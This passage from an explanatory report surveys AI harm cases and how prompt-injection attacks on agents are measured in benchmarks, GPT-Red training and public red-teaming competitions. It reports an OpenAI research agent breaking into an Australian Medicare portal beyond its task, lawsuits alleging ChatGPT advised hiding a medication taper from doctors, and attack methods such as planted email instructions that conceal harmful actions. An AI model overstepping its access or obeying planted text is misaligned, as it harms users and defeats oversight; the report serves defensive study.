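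The images harmed the people in them as soon as they appeared, so the cause of the harm is clear. The product's design made it worse because the same software both altered the photographs and published them. xAI first restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers, then announced in mid-January that it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom had opened an investigation.

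Written advice can also do harm, but it is much harder to prove that the output caused the injury. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle, had had epilepsy since she was 14. In late 2025 she learned that Amazon would lay her off, and she worried that her seizure medication was affecting her speech in job interviews. In January 2026 she asked ChatGPT about reducing her dose. She last took the drug around 10 February and died about two days later.

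Her parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 27 October 2026. According to *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* (Field, 2026), their central claim is that ChatGPT was effectively practising medicine without a licence. They allege that the model GPT-4o wrote a day-by-day schedule, unapproved by any doctor, for stopping the drug in about 25 days, and that some replies encouraged her to hide it from her doctors. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

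Some of the evidence comes from outside the complaint. City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* reports that the New York Times reviewed Wan's chat history and found that she had expressed concern about the reduction at least 158 times. Her neurologist told the newspaper that he wouldn't have considered taking her off the drug. The medical examiner recorded the cause of death as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, which can also happen to people who take their medication as prescribed. The finding makes the family's account plausible but doesn't establish whether ChatGPT's advice caused her death.

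OpenAI called the case "an incredibly heartbreaking situation" and said that newer models are better at recognising situations that need urgent attention. It had removed GPT-4o from the consumer version of ChatGPT on 13 February, before anyone found Wan's body, so the removal wasn't a response to her death.

IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* explains that the Model Spec, OpenAI's public rulebook for its models, treats the refusal to reproduce copyrighted text as a firm rule that users can't override, while its guidance on regulated medical advice has lower authority. The family's lawyers infer that OpenAI knew how to set a hard limit and chose not to set one for prescription drugs. Their argument doesn't depend on the model being old. A hard limit would have a drawback, though, because a model that refuses every question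 about medication would also turn away someone who wants to know whether to call a doctor.

### Safeguards in long conversations

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, talked to ChatGPT over several months before he died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its CEO, Sam Altman, that August. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, they allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in his parents. In its court filings, OpenAI denies responsibility for his death, according to CBS News' *California family pushes for AI chatbot protections after son's death*.

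According to the complaint, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as Adam did. The count shows that the subject came up constantly and that the conversations continued anyway. But a message urging someone to call a crisis line may also mention suicide, so the court will have to read the exchanges to learn what ChatGPT advised.

The best evidence for the general weakness comes from an August 2025 blog post by OpenAI, quoted in *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”*, which said that in long exchanges "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In OpenAI's example, the model correctly recommends a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages gives an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI had no commercial reason to exaggerate this problem. However, the statement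 is about the product in general and is not an admission about what happened to Adam.

A tester who enters one alarming message and receives the hotline number will record a success, but the failure OpenAI described appears only after a long exchange. A set of single questions could therefore miss it, and long exchanges take far more time to simulate.

In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* described updates meant to detect danger that builds up gradually in these conversations. In the company's own tests of GPT-5.5 Instant, safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and 52% in cases of harm to others, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Improves ChatGPT to Recognize Harmful Intent Over Time*.

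These percentages are hard to interpret without the starting rates. A relative improvement of 39% would raise the share of safe responses to about 70% if it started at 50%, or to about 97% if it started at 70%. The numbers suggest progress, but they come from the defendant, and a parent can't use them to work out how often the safeguard still fails.

Other families have brought similar cases. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in August 2025, and his family say that ChatGPT fed his delusions. In April 2026 the federal judge Richard Seeborg allowed a suit on behalf of Soelberg's estate to proceed alongside a California case over his mother's death. The ruling concerned only whether the two suits were too similar, so it is not evidence of fault (Legal Newsline, *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). The state court has joined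 the mother's case with a dozen others. According to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, the families were still waiting on 1 December 2026 to learn whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight states, from Arizona to West Virginia, also filed separate suits against OpenAI. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) reports that the complaints mainly allege that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe although its design put children and other vulnerable people in serious danger. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) points out that the eight states share the same lawyers and that their complaints contain long identical passages. Treating the complaints as eight separate discoveries would therefore count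 one investigation several times.

### An OpenAI agent in a Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an agent inside OpenAI was researching public spending on medicine. The task was innocent, and nobody attacked the agent. It first tried and failed to obtain non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then got past the restrictions on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs these events from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

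OpenAI described the agent's actions in general terms in its notice to Services Australia, the agency in charge. The agent found that it could use the portal's public reporting page to run commands on the server without a password. It then read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created and read back a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted anything, or kept a way back in. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles stressed that the portal held combined statistics and not individual records, according to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*.

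The damage found so far by the investigation was therefore fairly small. The delay in reporting the breach was more troubling. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It notified Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, by emailing an address meant for tips from the public. Nobody there noticed the message until the following afternoon, and it took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

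Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to Altman about the delay. He also said the investigation would examine why the government's own systems hadn't detected the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged that its models "took actions we did not intend" while looking up answers, and offered to brief the agency's security staff.

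The unusual failure was in how the agent pursued its task. It was asked to research medical spending, and it broke into a server after a refusal. No person told it to do so, and someone who asks for such research wouldn't expect it. The portal did have an ordinary software flaw, which a sceptic could again blame and which a human intruder could also have used.

An agent on sale might not do the same, because this one lacked the safeguards that OpenAI normally puts in its public models. Still, the case shows what such safeguards have to prevent, and that limiting hostile text wouldn't be enough, because the agent's instructions came from its own developer. The clerk could face a milder version if she asked her assistant to find a missing invoice and it searched a colleague's mailbox after failing to find it in hers.

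### How much a case report can prove

One well-documented case is enough to show that a failure is possible. After EchoLeak, no vendor can reasonably assume that an assistant is safe just because the employee never clicks on anything. Cases also help designers judge how bad a failure might be, if the cause of the harm is known. The cause is established for the Grok images but remains in dispute for the deaths of Adam Raine and Bowen Wan.

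A single case can't establish a failure rate, because a rate also requires the total number of uses. OpenAI says that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week. If one in ten million of them received dangerous advice each week, there would be 30 cases a week, or about 1,560 a year. A single lawsuit is compatible with that rate, but also with one a hundred times lower or higher. Most people who receive bad advice probably ignore it or recover, and some of the others never connect their injury with the chatbot.

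Publicly known cases also likely overrepresent failures that leave the injured person with a record. Moffatt had a screenshot, and the Raine and Wan families had chat histories. The victim of a successful EchoLeak attack would have seen only a broken image, and the operators of the Medicare portal noticed nothing until OpenAI wrote to them. Unnoticed data theft may never become public. Researchers look for the most striking flaw they can demonstrate and have little reason to publish failed attempts.

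Lawsuits and press coverage can increase even as a product becomes safer, because more people use it or because lawyers have learned how to bring such claims. To measure how often an attack works, someone has to run it a known number of times and record every failure as well as every success.

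## Laboratory experiments on attacks and defences

To get such counts, researchers attack a copy of a product, where the attacks can't do real harm. Nearly all of these experiments combine a system, a task, a forbidden outcome, an attacker and a judge. For the email assistant, the system would be the model with a mock mailbox. The task might be to summarise the morning's messages, and the forbidden outcome might be sending an invoice to an outside address. The attacker can send a limited number of hostile emails, such as ten, and the judge decides after each run whether the invoice was sent.

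Even when two experiments share this design, their attack success rates may not be comparable. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) sets two conditions for a fair comparison: both rates must estimate the same kind of thing, and each must measure it accurately.

The choice of attacker can break the first condition. Gray Swan, a security company, used its own attacking program, Shade, to test a model called Beam by inserting hostile text into 85 recorded agent sessions. A Claude model might do worse than a rival on this test simply because Shade had been trained by attacking Anthropic's Claude models, so the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) advises caution in comparing models' results. The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) deals with this problem by excluding any model that helped to create its attacks from scoring.

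Errors by judges cause problems with the second condition. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for indirect prompt injection, a language model judged 19.6% of the attacked runs successful, while fixed rules counted 15.4%. Small errors can also add up when an attacker gets many tries, because researchers usually count an attack as successful if the judge flags any of its outputs. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers, an attack that produces 100 harmless answers has about an 87% chance of at least one false success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes a case in which the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after correction for such errors.

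### AgentDojo and the cost of blocking attacks

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used version of this design. It simulates an office suite, the messaging program Slack, a travel agency and a bank. It has 97 user tasks, such as counting the day's appointments or paying a bill, and 27 attacker goals, such as forwarding a security code. Pairing every task with every goal in the same setting gives 629 test cases. For example, the office suite has 40 tasks and six goals, which gives 240 cases.

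In each case, the software puts the attacker's text somewhere a stranger could have put it, such as the body of an email, and gives the agent the user's task. Ordinary code then checks whether the agent sent the message or moved the money. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because text that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too.

AgentDojo reports the attack success rate and two measures of utility. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks it. Utility under attack is the share of attacked cases in which it completes the user's task without doing anything harmful.

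The first two matter because an email assistant that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero. Real tests can also produce misleadingly low rates by accident. In *INFUSE*, attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 3.2% of the time, but a spending limit had cut its runs short, so the low rate is weak evidence about its defences.

A filter can also make an agent look well defended while making it less useful. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter called PromptGuard on an agent built on Qwen3-4B, a small model that anyone can download. One of AgentDojo's attacks hijacked the undefended agent in 46.2% of cases and the filtered agent in 0.2%. But the filtered agent completed the user's task in only 16.2% of the attacked cases, compared with 31.9% for the undefended agent. The filter discards the whole suspicious message, including the information the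 user wanted.

Training a model to resist attacks can also make it worse at ordinary tasks. When He and colleagues taught Llama-8B, a small model from Meta, to imitate correct behaviour in the presence of attacks, the share of ordinary tasks that one version completed fell from 40.2% to 15.5%.

Task completion rates can mislead in the other direction, because an agent may complete both the user's task and the attacker's in the same run. He and colleagues count such a run as a completed task, whereas Debenedetti and colleagues don't. One defended model in the *PIPETTE* tests completed 92.5% of user tasks under attack, even though the attacker also succeeded in 30% of cases. Task completion and attack success rates therefore have to be reported together.

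The original AgentDojo results, from 2024, are now out of date. The best models then completed fewer than 66% of the tasks without any attack, and attacks succeeded against the best agents in fewer than 25% of cases. Adding a detector lowered the attack success rate to 8%. More capable models tended to be easier to hijack, partly because weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task as well as the user's. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that AgentDojo can check whether an agent is able to do the attacker's task by giving it that task as an ordinary request.

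Attack success rates vary among newer models without a simple pattern. *INFUSE* recorded rates of 26.3% against GPT-5, 12.6% against the later GPT-5.4 and 8.4% against the small GPT-5-Nano. Several defended models now resist AgentDojo's original attacks almost completely, although this is partly because the attacks have been public for two years.

### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

A fixed attack set is a weak test because a developer can easily learn to block those particular messages. Debenedetti and colleagues anticipated this and built AgentDojo so that other researchers could add new attacks.

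An adaptive attacker sees how a defence responds and tries something else. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to get past 12 published defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the papers introducing the majority of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

He and colleagues tested three defences both ways. Their adaptive attacker was a search program. One model rewrote the hostile text, another scored how close each version came to succeeding, and the program built on the promising versions. It could make up to 248 attempts per case.

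| Model and defence | Average success of five fixed attacks | Success of the adaptive search |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B with Meta-SecAlign | 0.8% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B with SecOPD | 0.5% | 30.0% |
| Llama-8B with PIPETTE | 0.4% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B with PIPETTE | 0.5% | 5.0% |

The defences look almost equally good against the fixed attacks. They differ clearly under the search, where PIPETTE, the researchers' own defence, does best on both models. Adaptation doesn't explain the whole difference between the columns, because the fixed attacks covered 420 cases, while the search covered 40 that He and colleagues had chosen because fixed attacks had already worked on an undefended model.

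Failing a test with a fixed set of attacks is more informative than passing it. If old, public attacks still work, the product is clearly weak, but if they fail, a determined attacker may need only a few more tries. Adaptive tests are also limited, because they show only what one attacker achieved with one budget. The search program in *PIPETTE* used a fairly small model to write its attacks, and He and colleagues acknowledge that a larger budget might have raised the attacks' success rates.

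### GPT-Red: training an attacker against its targets

People adapt well, but they are slow and expensive. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that OpenAI built for its browser agent. In July 2026, OpenAI announced a much larger automated attacker in a post titled *GPT-Red* (2026). A preprint of the same name by Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) gives the technical details.

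GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5 and was trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. In each round, the software picks an ordinary agent task and a place where an outsider could plant text, such as an email. GPT-Red receives a goal, such as getting private data sent out. It drafts an attack, tries it on the defending model, reads the result and revises the draft. Automatic checks then reject the submitted final version if it relies on changing something an outsider couldn't change.

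The defender then continues its task with the hostile text in place. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack succeeds. The defender earns one if it resists the attack and finishes the user's work, so it can't earn rewards by refusing everything. Training updates both models, and when the defender learns to resist one kind of attack, GPT-Red has to find another. In early trials with a single defender, GPT-Red often settled on a narrow set of techniques, so Wallace and colleagues had it attack several defenders with different weaknesses.

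OpenAI tested GPT-Red on scenarios it hadn't trained on, taken from a public competition, with the older GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the human testers. Part of this lead came from practising on the target. An ordinary GPT-5.5 that wrote a single attack did about as well as the people, and it improved considerably when it could test drafts on GPT-5.1. Wallace and colleagues add that the result doesn't mean GPT-Red is better than human testers in general, because people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it never generates.

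GPT-Red also attacked a working product, an agent made by Andon Labs that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and to cancel another customer's order. It also got the agent to order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The company says that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, failed one-sixth as often on its hardest direct prompt injection test as its best model from four months earlier. The preprint and the post report several other rates, which vary widely:

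| Test of GPT-5.6 | Failures |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct prompt injections | 0.05% |
| Human attacks from the competition | None, after correcting one scoring error |
| New attacks by GPT-Red on the competition's scenarios | Under 4% |
| Attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning | About 4% |
| Strong attacks, datasets and a domain kept out of training | 11% to just under 50% |

The smallest number is the least relevant to the clerk because it covers only direct injections, and a scammer's email is an indirect one. The bottom row reports the most demanding test, since OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half, and also held out all agentic coding tasks. Some of those failures may come from scoring errors or ambiguous tasks, which Wallace and colleagues say affect all their tests.

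OpenAI also says that the model's ordinary capabilities were unaffected and that it didn't become more likely to refuse legitimate requests. The post gives no figures for either claim, although AgentDojo shows why they would be useful.

Outsiders can't repeat the 84% test because OpenAI doesn't share GPT-Red, but they can attack GPT-5.6 with their own tools. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) describes a model that was trained to attack GPT-5.6 Terra and then attacked Sol, a more robust model in the same family, without further training. It succeeded in 2.9% of cases with one attempt and 7.3% with ten. On tasks involving GitHub, a site where programmers share code, the rates were 7.9% and 16.7%.

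These results support OpenAI's claim that Sol is hard to hijack, but only against an attacker that hadn't been trained on it. Further training on Terra raised an attacker's success rate within ten attempts from 6.1% to 45.0%. The researchers couldn't afford to repeat this training with Sol, and they don't present their figures for it as conclusive.

### PIPETTE: more attacks but less protection

He et al. tested the assumption that a red-teaming tool that finds more attacks will produce a safer model when developers train on those attacks. They used two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, each of which attacked Qwen3-4B on 560 pairs of user tasks and attacker goals. PISmith found 7,132 working attacks and hijacked the model at least once on 68.8% of the pairs. RL-Hammer found 4,282 and succeeded on 33.4%.

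The researchers trained one copy of the model on each collection. They then attacked both copies in AgentDojo with three methods that neither copy had been trained on, and recorded the highest of the three success rates. The attacker succeeded on 19 of 40 hard tasks against the copy trained on the larger collection, and on 11 against the copy trained on the smaller one.

He and colleagues suspect that PISmith got its higher count by using a few techniques on more tasks. An attacker rewarded for success gains little from finding a second technique once the first one works. *AutoPI* (2026) reports that most programs for prompt injection are designed for a high success rate and do not make variety an explicit goal.

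PISmith and RL-Hammer have features meant to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording. An attacker can satisfy them by rephrasing the same trick or adding irrelevant text. A model trained on many versions of one trick may learn to resist little besides that trick.

To check this explanation, He and colleagues had a language model describe the technique behind each successful attack, and they reduced the descriptions to a short list of basic techniques. Another model then scored, from 0 to 1, how well each list explained a separate set of attacks. RL-Hammer's score on Qwen3-4B levelled off at around 0.20. PISmith's score stopped rising early and sometimes fell, even as its collection grew.

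The researchers also built their own attacker, which earns an extra reward when a successful attack uses a technique missing from the list. Its score reached about 0.60. The next table shows the number of tasks, out of 40, on which attackers hijacked each trained model. It includes a second training method, in which the model imitates recorded examples of correct behaviour instead of learning from rewards.

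| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, rewards | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Llama-8B, rewards | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-8B, imitation | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 | 1 |

PIPETTE's attacker gave the best protection in every row of the table. It also found the most attacks, 8,299 on Qwen3-4B, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of the attacks' variety from the effect of their number. He and colleagues haven't compared the scoring model's judgements with human ones, and they don't claim that repetition is the only cause of the difference.

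### How much 40 tasks can show

Each task is worth 2.5 percentage points, so 19 and 11 hijacked tasks correspond to 47.5% and 27.5%. If the two results came from separate random samples of tasks, the standard error of the 20-point difference, which measures its typical variation by chance, would be:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.475 \times 0.525}{40}+\frac{0.275 \times 0.725}{40}} \approx 0.106$$

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, from roughly −1 to 41 points, so the data are compatible with a very large disadvantage from PISmith's attacks and, just barely, with no disadvantage.

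However, both models faced the same 40 tasks, so a better calculation uses only the tasks on which their results differed. The totals don't show how many such tasks there were. If the model with 11 losses lost only tasks that the other model also lost, all eight differences favour the same model, and chance alone would produce such a lopsided result less than 1% of the time. At the other extreme, if the models never lost the same task, the differences split 19 to 11, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 20% of the time.

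The tasks also resemble one another. All ten Slack tasks have the same attacker goal, and so do seven of the ten travel tasks. A model that is weak against one goal can fail many tasks at once, so the 40 tasks are less informative than 40 unrelated ones would be.

Training adds another source of chance, since the same model trained twice on the same attacks can turn out differently. *RAISED* (2026), a study of a similar defence, trained each model three times and reported the spread of results. The comparison by He and colleagues gives a single count for each model, so chance differences in training could account for some of the gap.

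The other three comparisons between PISmith and RL-Hammer differ by only one or two tasks, and one of them favours PISmith. Together, the four rows show no sign that the larger collection protects a model better, and they are only weak evidence that it does harm. The evidence that variety helps is somewhat stronger. On Qwen3-4B with rewards, PIPETTE had 8 losses and PISmith had 19, a difference of 27.5 points, with an interval of roughly 8 to 47 by the simple calculation. The other three rows differ in the same direction.

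### From causes to everyday rates

Experiments are a good way to show causes because researchers can change one thing and keep the rest the same. If an agent consistently transfers money when a hostile email is in the mailbox and consistently does not when the email is absent, the email caused the transfer.

The same method can show how much each part of a defence contributes. On Qwen3-4B, He and colleagues found that training with a simple pass-or-fail reward cut one attack's success rate from 46.2% to 3.6%. Teaching the model to look for planted instructions before acting lowered it to 2.4%, and finer feedback on each piece of the model's output lowered it to 1.4%. The finer feedback also raised the share of ordinary tasks completed from about 61% to 65%.

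OpenAI's comparison of GPT-5.6 with earlier models is weaker evidence that training against GPT-Red made the model more robust, because the models also differ in many other ways. A smaller experiment in the preprint is more convincing. Wallace and colleagues trained a small GPT-5-series model against three kinds of attacker: one that never changed, one that could try out its drafts first, and one that kept learning alongside the defender. The attacker that kept learning produced the most robust defender.

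A laboratory success rate is hard to apply to daily use. Suppose a clerk's AI assistant reads 20,000 emails a year, and each hostile email has a 4% chance of hijacking it. If one email in 10,000 is hostile, the clerk can expect 0.08 hijackings a year, or about one every 12 years. If one in 100 is hostile, she can expect eight a year. An experiment can estimate the 4%, but it can't estimate how common hostile emails are in daily use, because its designers decide how many to send.

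The 4% may be wrong for her office, because laboratory attackers often have advantages that a scammer lacks. The search program in *PIPETTE* could read every step the agent took and try again more than 200 times, while a scammer may never learn what the clerk asked her assistant to do. OpenAI's rerun of the competition also left out the safeguards that surround the model in a product. Wallace and colleagues say this makes its success rates higher than real attackers would achieve.

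Other differences make laboratory tests understate the risk in the workplace. A real attacker can pursue an outcome that the testers did not anticipate. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) introduces a benchmark for attacks whose results look much like a properly completed task. For example, the assistant might send the right invoice to the right accountant with one digit of the bank account number changed. A judge that checks only for emails to strangers would count this as a successful defence.

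Test requests also differ measurably from ordinary use. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compared two popular collections of harmful requests with 9,089 real chatbot queries. By a measure based on shared words, the test requests were about three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. Some difference is natural because most chatbot users aren't attacking the chatbot, and the comparison doesn't measure how closely the test requests resemble those of real attackers.

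## Public competitions and covert tests of commercial systems

In laboratory tests, the attacker is usually a program or a few researchers. A competition brings in hundreds or thousands of people, lets them choose their own methods and pays those who succeed. In a covert test, investigators use ordinary accounts to attack the product customers use, without telling the company.

Between the large competitions of 2023 and 2025, the targets changed from chatbots to agents:

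| | DEF CON 31 event | Agent Red Teaming Challenge | Indirect Prompt Injection Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | August 2023 | March–April 2025 | Late 2025 |
| Participants | 2,244 | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Targets | Models from eight developers | 22 models, 44 scenarios | 13 models, 41 scenarios |
| Reward | A graphics card for winners | $171,800 in prizes | $40,000 in prizes |
| Scoring | Points for completed tasks | AI judges, with human experts for appeals | Code checks the action, a model checks the answer |
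| Activity | 17,469 conversations | About 1.8 million attempts | 271,588 attempts |

### Fifty minutes at DEF CON 31

In 2023, visitors to DEF CON, a yearly hacker convention in Las Vegas, could attack language models from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI. SeedAI, AI Village and Humane Intelligence organised the event, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. The White House supported it, and *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023) called it the first public assessment of its kind.

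Contestants had 50 minutes for 21 tasks, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*. The format came from hacking games in which players pick separate challenges and collect points. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) lists the topics as information integrity, privacy and societal harm.

*Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data* reports 164,208 messages, or about eight conversations per person, with an average of nine messages per conversation. Anyone who tried every task had less than two and a half minutes for each, so the event favoured quick tricks. It was very unlikely to find the weakness in long conversations that OpenAI admitted two years later.

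These totals also include every unsuccessful attempt, so they don't measure how often the models failed. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses* points out that the full report, published the following year, didn't claim to settle how common such failures are. The event did expose wide gaps in the models' safeguards, and CyberScoop concluded from it that building a red teaming industry wouldn't be easy.

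The 2023 models are no longer in use, and the contest format has changed. *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* (2024), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that in 2024 the convention's second event asked participants to document flaws in a single model instead of collecting one-off prompts that worked on several. Participants looked for flaws missing from the model card, a public description of what the model is supposed to do. A winner describes the contest in CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge*.

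### 1.8 million attacks on agents

Gray Swan, the security company that later tested Beam, ran the Agent Red Teaming Challenge on its website over four weeks in spring 2025. The UK AI Security Institute sponsored it along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes the 44 scenarios. Each gave an agent simulated tools and rules to follow, and gave the attacker a goal that would break those rules. In one, the attacker tried to make a medical assistant disclose another patient's records.

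Participants didn't know which model they were attacking. They could write to the agent directly or plant text in data it would read. AI judges scored submissions quickly, and participants could appeal to experts from the British and American government institutes. Participants won prizes for their total number of successes, for speed, and for being the first to break a model.

The paper reports about 1.8 million attempts and over 62,000 successes, consistent with the "over 60,000" in its abstract. Only about 3.4% of attempts succeeded, but all 22 models failed repeatedly, and attackers achieved every type of violation they were asked to produce.

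Both results are possible because there were so many attempts. If participants had spread them evenly over all pairings of a model with a scenario, each pairing would have received about 1,860:

$$\frac{1{,}800{,}000}{22 \times 44} \approx 1{,}860$$

A model withstands a scenario only if all 1,860 attempts fail. At the average rate, about 64 would succeed. Even if only one attempt in a thousand worked, the retry formula would give about an 84% chance of at least one success, assuming independent attempts. The actual number of attempts for each pairing of model and scenario varied because new scenarios opened every week and some models joined late.

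Attackers need far fewer tries when they start with attacks that have already worked on some model. Zou and colleagues selected 4,700 strong attacks from the competition and ran them against 19 models. With one attack per scenario, the models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios. With ten, most models failed in nearly all of them. By comparison, ten independent attempts with a 3.4% chance each would succeed at least once only 29% of the time.

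Zou and colleagues also report an overall attack success rate of 12.7% per user session, nearly four times the rate per attempt. A session can presumably include several attempts. Measured per session, indirect prompt injection succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct attacks 5.7%. The gap was widest for prohibited actions, at 36.8% for indirect prompt injection and 4.2% for direct attacks.

That is a concern for email assistants, which routinely read text from strangers and may be able to act on it. But the comparison wasn't controlled, because participants chose where to spend their effort and one of the four goal categories had no results for indirect attacks.

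Prizes for the number of successes also encouraged people to reuse attacks that worked. One attack, which needed only a new harmful request each time, succeeded in 58% of scenarios on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The total of 62,000 successes therefore overstates the number of separate weaknesses, since a large collection can contain a lot of repetition, as in the *PIPETTE* experiments.

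### Hijacking an agent without the user noticing

Gray Swan's next competition, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), covered only indirect prompt injection and set a harder goal. An attack had to make the agent do something harmful and then give the user a final answer that showed no sign of it.

In one scenario, a user asks for a summary of urgent emails, and a marketing message in the inbox contains an instruction to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack works, the user gets a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline. The other scenarios included shopping, health care and home automation, as well as agents that write code or operate a computer through its screen.

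In most scenarios, an attack had to pass two checks. Ordinary code tested whether the harmful action had occurred, and a language model scored the final answer from 0 to 10 on criteria such as concealment. Participants could try an attack repeatedly before submitting it for judging. They made 67,634 submissions, of which 8,648 succeeded. The success rate was 12.8% per submission and 3.2% per attempt. Dziemian and colleagues report the per-attempt rate.

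Attacks succeeded least often against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5% of the time) and most often against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). Gemini failed at least once in each of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results (the organisers left out four from an opening round), and Opus failed in 13.

Opus's failures were concentrated in unusually few scenarios. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against it, which would be about 324 per scenario if spread evenly. If each attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, the retry formula would predict at least one successful attack in about 30 of the 37 scenarios. Uneven effort may partly explain why the actual number was lower, but Opus was probably weak in a few kinds of task and much harder to hijack in the rest. Its average failure rate would understate the risk for a company whose product does one of the weak tasks.

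The headline rates are also lower than the rates of harmful action because they count only attempts in which the assistant also concealed what it did. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and passed the concealment check on its final answer in about 53% of those cases, giving the 8.5% rate. The 16% figure is more relevant to an employer who mainly wants to prevent invoice leaks, because the leak occurs whether or not the assistant mentions it.

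Successes rose roughly in line with attempts throughout the competition, so the participants showed no sign of running out of ideas. A few skilled participants had a disproportionate effect on the results. One wrote 63 successful attacks that were minor variations on a single text, and together they worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A laboratory with a handful of testers might not employ someone with that skill. Automated attackers can partly compensate by working faster, but their attacks are not always varied enough.

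Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that broke Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model, while none of the attacks that broke Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. A developer can therefore learn more from one attack that breaks a strong model than from many that break a weak one. The attacks succeeded 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, which is some evidence of progress.

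Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta co-wrote the paper, and all three companies had models in the competition. The organisers reduced the risk of favouritism by hiding the models' names and giving each participant a different set of labels. Differences in the number of attackers don't seem to explain the ranking, since most models had between 130 and 160.

Participants could read the conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, advantages that a scammer would usually lack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability to attacks of this kind, rather than an estimate of how often real attacks succeed. "Upper bound" seems too strong, because someone with the same information and more resources might do better, as GPT-Red did in OpenAI's test.

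Like those from the laboratory, these rates can't be converted into everyday risk unless we know how much of the clerk's mail is hostile. The competitions also gave no prizes for accidental errors, such as confusing two suppliers' bank details.

The arena ran five more rounds between early 2026 and August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*. Gray Swan has also started a three-week public contest, with large prizes, for indirect prompt injection against production agents. The contest tests the software around the model as well as the model itself.

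### GAO's covert test of four chatbots

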